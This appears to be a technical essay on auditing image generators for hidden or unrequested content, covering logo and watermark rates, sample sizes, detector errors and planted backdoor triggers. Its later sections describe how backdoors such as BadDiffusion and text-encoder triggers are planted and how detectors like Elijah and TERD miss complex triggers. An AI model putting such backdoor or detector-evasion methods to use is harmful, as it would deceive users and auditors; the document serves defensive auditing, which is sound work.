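The most direct way to learn whether ordinary users will see the logo is to generate pictures from prompts that don't ask for it and count how many contain it. In the central experiment on this question, fine-tuned models drew an unrequested logo in 10% to 45% of their pictures, so a few dozen pictures would usually reveal it. Finding a logo that appears once in a thousand pictures takes about 3,000 pictures, and the method works only if the auditor knows what to look for.

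### A rate, a prompt set and a control

Let $Q$ be a stated set of prompts, none of which asks for the concept $C$. The unprompted rate is

$$\Delta_C(Q) = \Pr\big[G_{\text{suspect}}(z_T,c)\in C\big] - \Pr\big[G_{\text{control}}(z_T,c)\in C\big],$$

with the prompt $c$ drawn at random from $Q$ and the seed $z_T$ drawn at random in the usual way. Both models run at the same guidance scale and settings.

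The definition subtracts the control's rate because no prompt describes a whole picture, so the model has to fill in the rest. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for a picture of an MSNBC broadcast reporting a false story. The picture showed a real presenter whom the prompt had not named. A broadcast needs a presenter, so the model had to add a face that the prompt had not specified. For three of the 30 false claims tested, the model added credible details that the prompt had not requested.

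The details a model fills in can identify it. *CSF* (2026) describes a fingerprinting method that leaves one attribute in each prompt open, generates 30 pictures, and compares how often each possible choice appears. But many of these habits are common across models. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested drew some Apple logos on laptops. Such logos are no sign that a model has been tampered with if the public model it came from draws them just as often.

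A fine-tuned model may also differ from its parent for reasons unrelated to the logo. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that training for an artistic style tends to shift a model's biases too. The best control is therefore a model fine-tuned on the same pictures without the logo. If the auditor can't get one, several unrelated fine-tuned versions of the same parent would show how much such rates normally change with fine-tuning.

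### The same model with different prompts

With an empty prompt, the two noise guesses in the guidance rule are identical, so the guidance scale has no effect. The model then samples from the overall distribution it learned, which may reveal a pattern found throughout the training data. Few people use a generator this way, so the rate at which the pattern appears is weak evidence of what users see.

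Prompts that the model doesn't understand can have a similar effect. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, prompted the image service Midjourney with invented names, misspelt words, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts often returned nearly the same picture, such as a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. When the researchers combined the unknown words with familiar ones in longer prompts, the pictures followed the familiar words.

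A lawsuit shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, partly because the model sometimes drew Getty's watermarks. The High Court's judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (UK Judiciary, 2025), describes tests by both sides. Stability took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of users' prompts and made 4,000 requests to each of four versions of the model, and no watermarks appeared.

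One of those versions was 1.4. In 2022 a user reported that it "very frequently" drew a repeated iStock watermark when the prompt contained "vector art". Getty also got watermarks from version 1.4 in its tests, using captions from its own website and short prompts such as "Vector art spaceship".

The expert witnesses agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstate how common watermarks are, because the model had trained on Getty's pictures. Stability's expert accepted that Stability's sample probably understates how common they are, because the collection leans towards artists. He called Getty's tests valid as "a proof of existence" but not as evidence of probability. The judge concluded that she could not work out the probability of a watermark from any of the experiments. She could still rule on part of the trade mark claim, because that part depended on whether any real user in the UK had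 received a watermark. She found that at least one probably had with each of several early versions of the model.

The two sides' results are compatible. Suppose that one in 200 user prompts contains "vector art", and that half of the pictures from those prompts have a watermark and no other pictures do. The rate is then 50% for "vector art" prompts, zero for a set without them, and 0.25% for all users' prompts. An auditor's reported rate therefore has a definite meaning only if the auditor also specifies the prompt set.

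### A logo that no caption mentions

Jang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement, because they knew which training pictures contained a logo. They fine-tuned SDXL separately for each of eight invented logos, using either 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney collection or 78 tarot cards. Neither the training captions nor the test prompts, such as "A slice of cake" and "A man in the road", mentioned the logo. For each logo, they generated 100 pictures from new prompts and counted those in which a detector's similarity score passed 0.5.

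| Training pictures containing the logo | Logo rate, Midjourney pictures | Logo rate, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

A diffusion model learns during training which pictures go with which captions. If half the pictures with a given sort of caption contain a logo, a model that learned this perfectly would draw the logo in half its outputs for such captions. The measured rates are between 40% and 57% of what that model would produce. The shortfall may be due to incomplete learning, test prompts with no natural place for a logo, or logos the detector missed.

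The pattern has to recur across different pictures. In a smaller trial, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of one toy in many places and styles, again without mentioning it in the captions. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". The experts in the Getty case similarly said that a model trained on many copies of one watermarked picture would memorise the whole picture, but would probably need varied pictures that share the watermark to learn the watermark by itself.

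The effect also occurs in models other than SDXL. When every training picture contained the logo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew it in 27.63% of outputs after training on the Midjourney pictures and 44.88% after training on the tarot cards. FLUX drew it in 23.88% and 33.88%, respectively. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the three models by these figures, because the models differ in design and resolution.

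Like the scores for matching prompts, the score for matching the tarot cards' style barely changed. It was 0.872, compared with 0.880 for a model trained on unaltered cards.

The logo can also pass from one model to another. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on unfiltered pictures generated by the first, the second drew the logo too. An auditor should find out whether the control model was trained on the suspect model's pictures, since a control that has picked up the logo would hide the difference between the two models.

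### How many pictures are enough

If a feature appears in each picture independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ pictures all lack it is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

At the lowest rate for the Midjourney pictures, 10.5%, the chance that none of 30 pictures shows the logo is about 4%, but detecting rare behaviour takes far more pictures.

| True rate | Chance that 300 pictures all lack it | Pictures needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
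|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | about 30,000 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the true rate when an auditor sees no logo in $n$ pictures. The limit is about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 pictures without a logo put it at about 1%, which may not be low enough. At a rate of one in a million, a service that makes ten million pictures a day would still produce about ten with the logo daily, and an auditor would need about three million pictures without a logo to rule out that rate.

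These figures assume that each picture uses a new prompt drawn at random from the prompt set. Suppose the logo appears in half of all backpack pictures but nowhere else, and that one prompt in 500 involves a backpack. The logo then appears in 0.1% of all pictures. An auditor who generates one picture for each of 3,000 random prompts misses the logo about 5% of the time. An auditor who generates 100 pictures for each of 30 random prompts, also 3,000 in total, misses it about 94% of the time, because most sets of 30 prompts contain no backpack.

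The same complication applies to Stability's finding of no watermarks, because its 4,000 requests to each model came from only 1,000 prompts. The upper limit on the watermark rate for that prompt collection would be about 0.08% if the requests had been independent, but it is closer to 0.3% if pictures from the same prompt nearly always match in whether they have a watermark.

Generating many pictures per prompt helps to measure how a known feature varies between prompts. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used 3,217 prompts that did not specify gender and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. After removing pictures with no people or with people of different perceived genders, they had 2,293,295 left. With 200 pictures, the share of women for a single prompt is accurate to within about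 seven percentage points. To find a rare logo, it would be better to spread the same number of pictures over more prompts.

Telling two low rates apart also takes a large sample. If the control model draws a feature in 2% of pictures and the suspect model in 3%, the auditor needs about 3,800 pictures from each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

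Generating more images won't reveal a behaviour that needs a trigger unless the prompt set happens to include that trigger. One example is the logo that Jang and colleagues tied to the word "backpack".

### When the detector makes mistakes

Nobody wants to look through 30,000 pictures by eye, so the count usually comes from a detector. Suppose it recognises a fraction $s$ of the logos that are present and raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of the pictures without one. The rate it reports is

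$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If a model puts a logo in 0.1% of its pictures, a detector that finds 90% of logos and has a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about three real logos and 30 false ones in 3,000 pictures. A control model that never produces the logo will also get about 30 false alarms, and chance variation in the two counts is much larger than the difference of three. Comparing the counts therefore cannot show that the first model produces the logo, but a person could check all 33 flagged pictures in a few minutes.

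If the detector has the same error rates on both models' pictures, subtracting the control's reported rate removes the false alarms and leaves $(s-f)$ times the true difference, where $s$ is the share of logos the detector finds and $f$ is the share of logo-free pictures it flags. Missed logos also raise the upper limit on the true rate when the detector flags nothing. If it finds only 90% of logos, the limit after 300 pictures with no flags is 1.1% instead of 1%.

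Jang and colleagues checked their detector by asking people and the AI model GPT-4o to review pictures it had flagged. Both confirmed the logo in 85% of them. If that share holds throughout, the 10.50% in the table falls to about 8.9%, and false alarms make up about 1.6% of all pictures. The true rate may be higher than 8.9%, because the detector can miss heavily stylised logos. The study reports quality scores but no logo rate for the model trained on unaltered pictures, so readers can't subtract that rate directly. False alarms at this level can't explain rates of 25% to 45%.

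Errors that depend on a picture's content are harder to correct. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an automatic detector to compare how often two versions of Stable Diffusion sexualise women and men. It acknowledges that such detectors tend to flag more pictures of women as suggestive, so part of any measured gap between the sexes may come from the detector. An auditor would need to measure $s$ and $f$ separately for each group.

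### What released generators add

Brand logos appear in several current generators. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CIDER*, wrote 220 prompts that name no brand, such as one for a person working on a laptop in a coffee shop. They tested Imagen 4, Seedream 3.0, SDXL and FLUX.1. An AI model listed the brand elements in each picture with a confidence $s_i$ for each, from highest to lowest, and the neutrality score was

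$$\exp\Big(-0.75\sum_i 0.9^{\,i-1}s_i\Big).$$

A picture scores 100% if it has no brand elements, 47% if it has one certain element, and 24% if it has two. The four models averaged between 29.7% and 32.4%, so a typical picture scored as if it had between one and two certain brand elements. Adding words such as "no logo" to the request raised the averages only to between 33.7% and 38.8%.

Shen and colleagues chose subjects that tend to bring out brands, so these scores don't measure how often brands appear in ordinary use. They also counted resemblance to a brand's style, so a fairy-tale castle could count as Disney.

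Newer models may be more likely to add brands unprompted. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) reports average brand-presence scores of about 0.74 for FLUX and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.62 for SDXL and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But some of the benchmark's prompts name the brand and others hint at it, as "German car" does for BMW, so the newer models may score higher because they are better at drawing a recognisable BMW when the prompt suggests one.

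An absence of logos can be misleading too. In the comparison of laptop pictures, DALL-E 3 drew no Apple logos. Shen and colleagues left DALL-E out of their study because its safety filters and later processing often remove branded content. The image model inside the service may therefore produce logos that users never see.

A service can also add content that the image model would have left out. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* describes a study of 4,800 pictures from DALL-E 3. The system drew green pasture in 94% of dairy farm pictures and outdoor scenes in 91% of pig farm pictures, although most farm animals in rich countries live indoors. The language model GPT-4 rewrote each request before it reached DALL-E 3, and its rewrites of "A dairy farm" always described cows on pasture. When the researchers suppressed the rewriting,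 DALL-E 3 drew 96% of pig farms and 60% of dairy farms indoors.

Settings are part of the input as well. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) describes a journalist's test of Grok Imagine, xAI's video generator. Her prompt did not ask for nudity, but she had selected the "spicy" setting, which is meant to add provocative content. The incident is a serious safety failure, but it doesn't show what the model does at its ordinary settings, and one report can't establish how often this happens.

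A prompt's tone can affect how sexualised the generated pictures are, even when that tone has nothing to do with sex. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated pictures from negatively worded prompts as more sexualised, whether they showed women or men. They rated pictures of women from neutral prompts as significantly less sexualised, so a test with only neutral prompts would have missed the effect.

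Social biases raise a different problem for the definition, because there is no control model without gender to compare against. Girrbach and colleagues found that the five models mostly put women in caring roles and men in technical or physical work, and showed too few women in financial activities. A researcher has to compare such results with an outside standard, such as equal shares or the real proportions in an occupation. The farm study used figures from US agriculture.

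Some motifs recur whatever the starting picture. Digital Camera World's *How creative is AI?* describes an experiment in which one AI system captioned a picture and another drew a new picture from the caption, for 100 rounds. The pictures drifted towards 12 common motifs, among them stormy lighthouses and gothic cathedrals. The researchers got the same general result with four image generators, so a single generator is unlikely to be responsible, but the captioning system may have contributed.

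### Searching for a pattern nobody has named

The auditor has a photograph of the logo and can build a detector for it. Without the photograph, the auditor would have to find the logo by noticing that it recurs in the generated images.

Simonen and colleagues automated such a search. They collected 757,728 Midjourney pictures made from 189,432 short prompts by real users, converted them to CLIP vectors, and grouped pictures whose vectors were very close. Most groups were uninteresting because similar prompts give similar pictures, so they discarded a group if one word appeared in at least half of its prompts, or if the prompts were too close in meaning. That left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, nearly 5% of the collection.

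The search covered only prompts of up to 25 characters, so that share is not an estimate for Midjourney as a whole. Simonen and colleagues also chose the cut-offs by inspecting the results of more than 100 settings. In a collection this size, some unrelated prompts will give similar pictures by chance. Running the same search on another generator with the same prompts would show how many groups to expect.

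The method would probably miss the auditor's logo because it compares whole pictures, and a backpack, a mug and a shop front with the same small logo have little else in common. The auditor could instead cut out every logo-like region, as the first stage of Jang and colleagues' detector does, and group the ones that look alike. This takes more pictures than spotting a known logo, because the auditor can notice an unknown one only if it repeats. If the logo appears in 0.1% of pictures, the auditor needs about 6,300 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it in at least three.

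People and AI models also notice more when they see pictures together. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check training pictures for tampering. It missed many altered pictures when it saw them one at a time, but often caught the repeated logo when it saw several at once. The method did not catch every altered picture, and they give examples rather than a detection rate.

Other tools search through prompts. OpenBias, as *MineTheGap* (2025) describes it, proposes possible biases for a set of captions, uses a vision model to answer fixed questions about the pictures, and adds up the answers. It can find only the biases it proposes, and an invented logo is unlikely to be among them. *MineTheGap* repeatedly alters prompts to find ones whose pictures share features that the prompt did not specify. Setting was the most common category among the regularities it found. *Exposing Hidden Biases in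 Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) presents a similar search that needs no ready-made list of biased prompts, and recommends it for checking models whose developers have tried to remove bias.

A prompt search looks for the worst cases, so the model will produce unrequested content more often on the prompts found this way than in ordinary use. The search also checks many possible patterns, and some will look real by chance. If an auditor tests 200 patterns that don't exist, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, about ten will appear to exist.

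In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search for patterns in the behaviour of language models and image generators, then checked the reported patterns on new outputs. With existing search methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

Their basic remedy is to spend half the budget on searching and half on testing the candidates with new queries. The test converts each p-value into an e-value, $E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With $K$ candidates and a tolerated share $\alpha$ of false discoveries, it accepts the $k$ patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest $k$ at which

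$$\frac{k\,E_{[k]}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. The guarantee holds even if the patterns overlap, as "a logo on backpacks" and "a logo on bags" do. It brought the share of false discoveries down to about the 10% target, but on average the searches also found 36% fewer real patterns. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with a method called DISCO, which does not require the number of candidates in advance.

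Suppose the auditor's search produces 200 candidates, one of which is a small red logo on backpacks. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a pattern needs an e-value of 2,000 to be accepted on its own, which means a p-value of about 6 in 100 million. If the control model draws such a logo on at most one backpack in a thousand, seven logos in 300 new backpack pictures from the suspect model would be enough. If the suspect model draws the logo on 1% of backpacks, it would appear about three times in 300 pictures and usually fail the test. In 3,000 pictures, it would appear about 30 times and pass easily.

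## Which criterion does an auditor need?

An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release mainly needs the unprompted-generation criterion. It is the only one of the five that measures what the model does, on which prompts and how often, compared with a model that lacks the behaviour. For a memorised image or a suppressed concept, the auditor also needs a strict form of reachability, in which the input carries too little information to specify the picture. The other criteria mostly help the auditor choose what to test.

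### What users see and what an attacker can get

The unprompted rate, measured over users' real requests, shows how often ordinary users see the logo. Suppose one request in a million contains a certain odd phrase, and the logo appears in half the pictures for that phrase. The rate is then 0.00005%, which would worry few people if the behaviour were an accident.

An average over ordinary prompts is not enough if somebody planted the phrase, because that person can type it every time. To assess the risk from an attacker, the auditor needs the largest increase over all the inputs the attacker can supply, and the average does not limit how large that increase can be. An audit report should therefore give the average for ordinary use and, separately, the worst case found, and describe the inputs searched.

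### Content that never appears

Some people would object that stored content matters even if no ordinary prompt brings it out. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back released weights, and users can search for inputs that no tester tried or retrain the model. In earlier experiments, a short search recovered most of the memorised images that pruning had hidden, and minutes of fine-tuning brought back many erased objects.

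The objection holds for open weights, but it mainly gives an auditor more inputs to consider. The auditor can measure how much effort it takes to get the content through a search or a little retraining, and compare that with the effort needed to get the same content from a model that never had it.

That comparison gives different answers for different content. Jang and colleagues taught SDXL an invented logo with 78 tarot cards, so a logo already stored in the weights saves a determined user very little work. But a user who does not have a particular photograph of a private person cannot teach it to another model, so a model that has memorised the photograph gives that user something new, even if it rarely reproduces it.

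A model may also store content that no practical procedure can extract. This content does little harm to users now, though it could matter in a dispute about what the developer copied during training. Search methods also tend to need less compute over time. When a better method appears, a company can withdraw a hosted model but not weights that people have already downloaded, so signs of stored content justify a longer search before an open release.

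### Matching the test to the behaviour

The four hidden behaviours require different evidence.

| Hidden behaviour | Claim to show | Criterion | Evidence that counts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted response | The trigger makes the logo appear | Unprompted generation, with and without the trigger | Logo counts for the same prompts with the trigger added and left out | The same pairs of prompts in the parent model |
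| Untriggered insertion | The logo appears too often in ordinary use | Unprompted generation | Logo counts over many different ordinary prompts | A model fine-tuned on the same pictures without the logo |
| Memorised image | The model supplies the picture's details | Reachability from an input that cannot specify the picture | Near-copies from a caption, or from a search with a fixed budget | Similar pictures made after the model's release |
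| Suppressed concept | The model can still supply the concept's appearance | Reachability or editability with limited input | Varied new examples, or unusually fast relearning | A comparable model that never learned the concept |

A planted response needs two comparisons, because adding a word changes the picture in any model. If $p$ is the logo rate, the effect of the trigger is

$$D = \big(p^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{with}} - p^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{without}}\big) - \big(p^{\text{control}}_{\text{with}} - p^{\text{control}}_{\text{without}}\big).$$

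Suppose adding "hiking" to backpack prompts raises the logo rate from 2% to 6% in the parent model, because hiking gear often carries logos. If adding the same word raises the rate from 2% to 80% in the suspect model, then $D$ is 78 − 4 = 74 percentage points, and the word is almost certainly a trigger.

For a memorised image, the control is usually another picture, because hardly anyone can retrain a large generator without one photograph.

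The control for a suppressed concept is the hardest to get, because it requires training a generator on data without that concept. An easier substitute is a similar concept that first appeared after the developers collected their data, such as a newly launched product. If the test "recovers" the new product as often as the suppressed concept, it is measuring the generator's general skill with pictures.

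Each criterion has a use in this work, as long as the auditor doesn't draw more from it than it can support.

| Criterion | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Density | One model, or one prompt, fits the picture better than another; a sharp peak suggests a stored image | How often the picture appears |
| Reachability | Some input returns the picture; with a small input and failed controls, that the model stored it | That ordinary users will meet it |
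| Editability | The model can supply a part of the picture that the input left out | Anything about the parts the input supplied; absence, if the edit fails |
| Decomposition | Which words or internal features can produce or change the content | That the model stored the whole picture, or builds it from those parts |
| Unprompted generation | How often the content appears, for stated prompts and settings | Absence on other prompts; who put the content there |

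### How a planted trigger behaves

Research on triggers in diffusion models began in 2022. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented BadDiffusion, an attack that puts the trigger in the starting noise. One of Chou and colleagues' models generated ordinary faces from ordinary noise, but produced a particular picture of a cat when the noise contained a faint pattern shaped like eyeglasses. They could plant such a response by briefly fine-tuning an existing model with as little as 5% of the data altered. The usual quality scores would not reveal it, because nobody computes them on noise that contains the trigger.

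In the same year, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, put the trigger in the prompt. They altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, and planting one trigger took less than two minutes. Ordinary prompts still produced normal-looking pictures. When a prompt contained a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter, the model generated a subject chosen in advance instead of the one requested. Other triggers added an attribute, such as a style, to the requested picture.

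Later attacks are more varied. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with nine attacks, and it sorts their effects into five kinds: the model returns a fixed picture, pastes a patch into its output, adds an object, replaces an object or changes the style. A planted logo would be a patch or an added object, and would be harder to notice than a fixed picture because everything around the logo still varies from one output to the next.

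The trigger's location also determines who can use it. A hosted service normally draws the starting noise itself, so an outsider can't insert a pattern there but can type a strange character in the prompt. Someone who distributes a model with the program that runs it can control both the noise and the prompt.

### Why inverting the suspicious picture does not find the trigger

Inversion looks for one input that returns one picture. A trigger is a pattern $\tau$ that works with nearly every seed and a wide range of prompts, so that

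$$\Pr_{z,c}\big[G(z,\,c\oplus\tau)\in C\big]$$

is high, where $c\oplus\tau$ means the prompt with the trigger inserted. An auditor who inverts the backpack photograph searches through seeds while keeping the prompt fixed. If the trigger is a word or a character, that search never tries it.

In the attack by Struppek and colleagues, for example, the altered model and the clean one have the same denoising network. If the auditor gives both models the same prompt embedding, inversion returns the same seed and the same reconstruction from each, with the same errors, so the auditor could not tell the models apart by checking the seed.

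Optimising the prompt embedding does not solve the problem, because the search may find an embedding that makes the model draw the logo but might not match any text a person can type. PEZ searches for readable prompts, but it doesn't use the suspect generator, so it can't reveal what somebody planted there.

Inversion might succeed in one case, when the trigger is in the noise and the auditor has the exact target picture. The recovered seed could then contain the trigger, but it could also contain a noise-like remainder, and with only one seed the auditor could not easily tell the two apart. Inverting a photograph that only resembles the target might produce a very different seed.

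### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Defenders therefore search for the trigger itself, and they can do so without knowing what picture it produces. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first such detector for diffusion models. It relies on a side effect of planting a trigger in the noise: the pattern shifts the network's output by an amount proportional to the pattern. The detector looks for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

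$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\Big\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\lambda$ is the assumed size of the shift, set to 0.5 in their main case. It then adds the recovered pattern to many noise samples and generates pictures. If the pictures are nearly identical, the model probably has a planted response. An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 altered models and reported accuracy close to 100%.

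The weak point is the fixed value of $\lambda$, since different attacks shift the output by different amounts. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, removed the need to guess it. They compare the network's errors on two independent noise samples that carry the same candidate pattern $r$. Near pure noise, their loss is roughly

$$\Big\|\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon_1+r,t)-\epsilon_1\big]-\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon_2+r,t)-\epsilon_2\big]\Big\|-\lambda\|r\| .$$

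With the true trigger, the shift is the same for both samples and cancels. The last term, where $\lambda$ is now a small weight, keeps the search from settling on an empty pattern. On a clean model the search still ends with a pattern close to zero, so a large recovered pattern indicates a planted response.

Mo and colleagues reported perfect detection on 100 clean and 120 altered models. When they retested *Elijah*, it detected only 52% of the models altered with BadDiffusion in one setting. Against TrojDiff, another attack through the noise, it flagged every model, including the clean ones.

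The same thing then happened to TERD. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested both detectors on 200 altered and 100 clean models, using the attacks' standard triggers and a set of more complex ones. The table gives the percentage of altered models each detector caught. VillanDiffusion is a third attack of this type.

| Attack | Elijah, standard triggers | Elijah, complex triggers | TERD, standard triggers | TERD, complex triggers |
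|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89.1 | 25.0 | 96.2 | 11.7 |
| TrojDiff | 43.2 | 15.9 | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | 11.5 | 8.2 | 88.9 | 5.8 |

The paper's detector identified every model with a standard trigger and between 76% and 98% of those with complex triggers. But the detector's designers chose the complex triggers themselves, and two earlier detectors also seemed nearly perfect until other people tested them.

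These results matter most when a detector finds nothing. In the BadDiffusion test, TERD passed all the clean models. It missed 3.8% of the altered models with standard triggers, so a pass divides the odds of a planted trigger by about 26. It missed 88.3% of those with complex triggers, and in that case a pass leaves the odds almost unchanged. An auditor doesn't know which kind an attacker would have chosen, and should assume complex triggers.

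The tests in the table also used small models that draw 32 × 32 pictures without a prompt. Mo and colleagues excluded text triggers because they think cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the prompts deals with them easily. That seems optimistic, since researchers have since tested triggers such as an invisible character and the sentence "I like this photo.", and a person reading prompts would not find either suspicious.

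### Flagging a prompt that contains a trigger

For text triggers, most detectors examine prompts one at a time as they reach the model. The strongest recent results come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, whose method is called NDDL. It records three things at every denoising step: the attention paid to each word, the latent, and the predicted noise. It reduces these to a short list of numbers $r_t$, and a small network learns from harmless prompts how the list normally changes from one step to the next. For a new prompt, the error is

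$$E_t = \tfrac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\|^2,$$

where $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the small network's prediction and $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the largest average is too high.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. NDDL classified between 96.8% and 99% of the prompts correctly. No single kind of record was enough. Attention alone gave 63.5% accuracy in one test, and the latent or the noise alone gave about 59%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer architecture, accuracy against one attack was 91.2%.

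NDDL can also locate the trigger by replacing each word in turn with a nearly meaningless one and checking whether the error falls. This identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger. An auditor could then add the suspected words to fresh prompts and measure $D$.

NDDL learns what is normal from the suspect model itself. If somebody inserted a logo that appears for ordinary prompts, the logo would be part of that normal behaviour and NDDL would have no basis for flagging it, so the auditor still has to count logos.

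A larger limitation is that half the test prompts already contained the trigger. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) also aims to classify inputs, assuming access to the weights and a few harmless prompts but no knowledge of the attack. A platform can run such a detector on its users' requests, since an attacker has to send the trigger eventually. An auditor working before release has no user requests to check and must find the trigger another way.

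Trying every possibility works only for the shortest triggers. Generating three pictures for every token in Stable Diffusion 1.4's vocabulary, about 150,000 in total, takes a lot of computation but is possible. But there are 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and about $3\times10^{23}$ sequences of five.

Even on live requests, most alarms would be false, as with detectors for rare logos. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a detector that caught 98% of those prompts and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would raise about 200 false alarms for each correct one.

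With the weights and a known parent model, some checks take much less work. The attack by Struppek and colleagues changes only the text encoder, and Stable Diffusion normally uses a public encoder unmodified, so an auditor could detect any change by comparing the suspect model's encoder file with the public original. If the files differ, the auditor can run the same tokens and phrases through both encoders and look for those whose embeddings differ most, without generating any images. Neither check would reveal a trigger planted in the denoising network.

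### Comparing two models without a suspect picture

The discussion so far started from a photograph of a backpack, but *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that needs no such starting point. Its method, CompCon, compares two generators, looking for things that one draws and the other does not, and for the kind of prompt that brings out the difference.

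CompCon gives both models the same prompts and arranges the pictures for each prompt in two rows. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists what appears more often in the top row. CLIP then checks each suggestion $a$ across all the prompts. A prompt counts as showing the difference if

$$s(a,I_1)>t \quad\text{and}\quad s(a,I_1)-s(a,I_2)>\delta,$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the suggestion and a model's pictures, and $t$ and $\delta$ are thresholds. Next, a language model describes what the prompts that show the difference have in common and writes new prompts to fit that description. CompCon generates pictures from the new prompts, counts how many show the difference, and uses the result to improve the description.

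CompCon compared PixArt with a fast version of SDXL and found that PixArt added flames when prompted with strong emotions, and wet streets when prompted with bleak city scenes. For prompts about occupations, Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated more African American people in media jobs than Playground 2.5 did. Neither finding shows which model is at fault, since the method only identifies differences between models.

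To test CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues built 60 artificial differences by secretly adding a phrase, such as "neon colors", to one of two otherwise identical prompts. Each case had 50 prompts with the difference and 200 without. A language model compared CompCon's answers with the correct ones, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related answer. CompCon's first guess averaged 0.60 for the visual difference, against 0.47 for the best earlier method. Its description of the prompts averaged 0.64 after five rounds of refinement. Finding the visual differences costs about 50 cents, and each round adds about two cents.

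An auditor could compare the suspect model with its parent. The two would share most behaviours, so any difference would deserve attention. But the benchmark put each difference in a fifth of the prompts, and a hidden behaviour may be far rarer. The search for visual differences uses batches of 50 prompts with three pictures each. A logo in 45% of pictures would appear about 68 times in one batch, whereas a logo in 0.1% of pictures has only a 14% chance of appearing at all. A small logo may also barely change CLIP's score for the whole picture.

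CompCon is therefore a good way to find common, unexpected changes, which the auditor should then confirm on new prompts.

### The odds for the backpack

In the photograph example, suppose the auditor starts with odds of 1 to 100 that somebody trained the model to draw the logo. As in the search for memorised images, after each test the auditor multiplies the odds by the probability of that result if somebody did, divided by its probability if nobody did.

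The auditor's first result was a nearly perfect reconstruction. In the control experiment by Xiang and colleagues, plain inversion produced a recognisable image of Taylor Swift from an untrained network in 86% of attempts. If a control model passes that often, a pass multiplies the odds that the audited model was trained on the content by at most $1/0.86 = 1.16$, even if a model trained on it always passes. The odds rise from 1:100 to about 1:86.

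The stricter test, TINA+, had no false positives in 50 attempts on the untrained network and succeeded 94% of the time for one celebrity on an erased model. Zero in 50 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 5.8%, so a success multiplies the odds by roughly 16 or more. A factor of 16 would bring the odds to about 1 to 6.

But the factor of 16 holds only if the alternative is an untrained network, and the relevant alternative is the parent model. If the parent reproduced the logo in 90% of attempts, the factor would be at most 1.11.

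Now let the auditor generate pictures from ordinary backpack prompts instead. Suppose the parent model draws no such logo in 3,000 pictures, which puts its rate at no more than about 0.1%. For a model trained on the logo, take 10.5%, the lowest rate that Jang and colleagues measured on the Midjourney pictures. Each picture with the logo then multiplies the odds by 105, and each picture without it multiplies them by 0.896. Three logos in 30 pictures give

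$$105^3 \times 0.896^{27} \approx 60{,}000,$$

which turns odds of 1 to 100 into about 600 to 1. Even if a trained model drew the logo in only 1% of pictures, the same three logos would give a factor of nearly 800.

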